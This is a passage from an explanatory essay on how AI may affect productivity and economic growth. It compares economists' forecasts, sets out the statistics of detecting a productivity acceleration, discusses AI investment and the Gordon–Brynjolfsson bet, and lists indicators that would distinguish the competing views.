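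Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's. In proportional terms, nearly half of that gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, and another third from how many of those tasks firms will find worth automating. Only about a sixth comes from the saving on each task, which the workplace trials measure.

Workers' reports already give some evidence that the lowest estimates are too low. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI takes on 4.6% of work within ten years, and the modest scenario implies 4% by 2030. In the survey of American workers, the share was already about 7% by August 2025, and the time they said they saved implied a TFP gain of up to 1.0%, more than Acemoglu expects in a decade. His estimate can still be right if most of the saved time is lost or if workers exaggerate it. But executives, who are better placed to notice lost time, put the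 gain at 0.2 points a year by the summer of 2026, which is also above his 0.12.

For much more capable AI, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more of the tasks AI can do makes up for less of the tasks it can't. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. Suppose AI makes a share s of tasks free while wages and the cost of capital stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per unit of input is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s)². With an elasticity of zero, where the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, it is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s).

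| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by, elasticity 0.5 | Output multiplied by, elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |

If the elasticity were 1, making even one task free would make output unlimited. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the value economists choose, and estimates range from below 1 to above 1. In either column, most of the gain comes from the last tasks. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of these "weak links".

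Historical evidence partly supports this view. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their seminar at Princeton (2026), but that growth was not explosive.

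Forecasters who expect explosive growth think the bottlenecks will ease sooner. Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because he expects automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Others expect AI to automate research itself, so that better technology produces still better technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, examines the conditions under which this could produce unlimited growth. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because researchers still depend on physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

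Karger and colleagues find that economists and AI experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI will get. Economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, their median forecast for GDP growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, while the AI experts' was 5.3%. A forecaster could therefore become certain that AI will be extremely capable and still be very unsure about growth.

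Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to become extremely capable but still think growth above 10% is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth requires fast automation across the whole economy, buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it. People must also keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on care, land or other things that stay scarce. They suggest starting from how much richer people will be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year. This doesn't rule out very fast growth, but it is a good check on forecasts that casually move from 3% to 15%.

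### How long an acceleration takes to show

Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. Suppose it varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a round figure chosen for illustration. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √n. If AI raises growth by d points, the rise reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real change from noise, after

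n = (2 × 1.5 ÷ d)² years

This formula assumes that economists know the old trend exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from past years that were just as noisy. If they use the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, the waits become much longer:

| Rise in annual growth | Years needed if the old trend is known | Years needed if the trend comes from 12 noisy years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | Never |
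| 1 point | 9 | 36 |
| 3 points | 1 | Just over 1 |

"Never" appears in the table because the starting growth rate is a 12-year average with a standard error of 0.43 points. No amount of later data can distinguish a half-point rise from error in that starting rate.

With a standard deviation of 1 point, the waits in the middle column would be 16 years, 4 years and under a year. The formula probably exaggerates the noise over long periods, because some swings reverse, as the pandemic's did. But it is too optimistic in other ways. It assumes that AI's whole effect arrives at once, when a gradual effect would take longer to see. Even after nine years, noise would keep a true rise of one point from passing the test about half the time.

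US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle. On these assumptions, the difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of 0.75, so it is far from statistically significant.

### How far current figures should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks that without AI productivity would grow by 1.5% a year, and gives equal chances to four views about how much AI is adding now. The latest annual figure is 2.1%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how likely that figure would be if the view were true:

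| AI is now adding | Expected growth | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.5 points | 2.0% | 25% | 32% |
| 1 point | 2.5% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 points | 4.5% | 25% | 9% |

The last column is rounded. After one year, the probabilities of the first three views barely change, while the last view loses nearly two-thirds of its probability. A view that AI was already adding 10 points would be left with almost no probability. The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a measure adjusted for the business cycle that grew by only 0.2% in the year to late 2025, but one such year is weak evidence against a gain of half a point.

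These results apply only to what AI is doing now. Almost all of the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios comes after 2027, so the 2026 figures are compatible with all of them. Growth of 2.1% this year is therefore not a reason to abandon a forecast of 15% growth by 2030. But each year of ordinary growth leaves less time for the acceleration. If productivity growth were still near 2% at the end of 2028, GDP growth would have to rise to about 15% within two years for that forecast to hold.

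Comparing industries may help sooner than waiting for national averages, because shocks that hit every industry, such as a recession or a trade shock, partly cancel out. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), compared each sector's use of AI in 2025 with the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Leaving out retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, more than doubled the link, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient observation is risky. He also thinks slow productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI is failing, since the part of a J-curve when productivity is understated can last more than a decade. Disappointing national figures in the next few years should therefore lower a forecaster's odds of large gains only a little,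 unless surveys show that firms aren't reorganising.

### What investment adds

Spending on data centres shows what companies expect to earn, and they may be wrong. Each company may also have good reason to spend even if the industry as a whole is spending too much, because a company that stops could lose customers to its rivals. A surge in investment can also raise labour productivity temporarily, so RAND, a research organisation, prefers TFP as a long-run guide.

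Companies are also increasingly borrowing to pay for AI investment. Wells reports that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, because their spending was growing faster than the cash coming in. One $29 billion expansion at Meta used $26 billion of debt. If the returns disappoint, lenders and pension funds will share the losses, and a wider slump could follow. GDP would then fall for financial reasons, and we would learn little from the fall about whether AI was useful. After 2000, for example, investment in information technology stalled while productivity growth rose.

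The spending is still some evidence that AI will affect the economy. Technology companies see their own orders and usage months before statisticians do, and lenders examine the companies' finances before buying their bonds. Those who expect almost no effect from AI have to explain why so many well-informed people would be making the same mistake.

But the spending doesn't imply explosive growth either. Suppose that all $740 billion the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026 went on AI equipment that lasts four years, and that investors wanted a 10% return. The equipment would have to bring in about $230 billion a year before running costs, or 0.7% of US GDP. If the companies spent as much every year for four years, they would need about $930 billion a year by the end, or nearly 3% of GDP. Some of this revenue would come from abroad, and not all the spending is on AI or on short-lived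 equipment, so the revenue needed from the United States is smaller. The spending would therefore be justified if AI's effect turned out to be near the OECD's or Goldman Sachs's estimates, without growth of 15%.

### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson have a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s, registered on Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by a business partner of Brynjolfsson. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that the stakes are $400. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson argued that AI would affect almost every industry,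 though with the delay that the J-curve predicts.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. Productivity grew by about 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the first quarter of 2026, then at annualised rates of 2.1% and 3.6% in the next two quarters. It is now about 15.5% higher than at the end of 2019, and he needs it to be about 19.5% higher by the end of 2029. Growth of roughly 1.1% a year until then would be enough, which is the rate in the decade that made Gordon pessimistic.

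Fourteen forecasters answering the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* on the prediction site Metaculus give Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. With the same 1.5-point standard deviation as before, his chance is about 70% if the trend falls back to 1.5%, and nearly 90% if it stays at 2.1%. The forecasters therefore seem to expect a return to the slower trend or a badly timed recession.

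A win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't show that generative AI had caused the growth. Daniel Rock, his co-author on the J-curve paper, told Geekway's author that the AI effect in today's productivity figures probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up.

The slow 2010s may also have been a misleading starting point. Gordon and Sayed (2024) estimate that productivity would have grown by 1.9% a year in that decade, instead of 1.1%, without the effects of the 2008–09 recession and the rehiring that followed it. By that estimate, the underlying rate was already above the 1.8% that Gordon had earlier bet against. BLS's 1.5% average for 2007–19 partly avoids this problem because it covers a whole business cycle.

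Moll and Imas have bet against the opposite extreme, explosive growth. They win if US real GDP per person grows by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

### Signs that would separate the forecasts

Forecasters should give the signs below more weight than another good or bad quarter of national productivity. The thresholds are judgements, set high enough that an ordinary good year shouldn't cross them. Several follow Soto and colleagues, who warn that investment could slow either because companies have built enough capacity or because they expect lower returns, so the investment sign needs to be read alongside a second figure. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" could also give an early signal, once there are better data on how companies use their computing.

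| Sign | Threshold | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| TFP in industries that buy AI but sell little of it, such as finance | Grows 1 point a year faster than in 2007–19 for three years running | Gains from using AI on the scale of the OECD's estimates |
| Gap in output per hour between the industries most and least exposed to AI | Widens by 1 point a year more than its earlier trend until 2028 | The OECD or Goldman Sachs; if it widens no faster than before, Acemoglu |
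| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | Averages 2% a year for three years, as in 1996–2004 | AI matters as much as computers did |
| Share of working time that tasks done with AI would otherwise take | Passes 12% by the end of 2027, with savings on each task still above 20% | Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario |
| Output per hour in countries that mostly buy AI, such as Canada and Germany | Growth rises by half a point for five years | Gains from using AI, as opposed to a boom in selling it |
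| AI-linked investment and firms' use of AI | Investment falls for a year while use keeps growing | A repeat of computers after 2000; if use falls too, Acemoglu |
| US labour productivity | Grows by more than 4.5% in a year when hours worked also rise | AI is adding about 3 points or more |
| GDP and unemployment | GDP grows by more than 4% while unemployment passes 6%, with no recession just before | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which unemployment nears 12% by 2030, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports |
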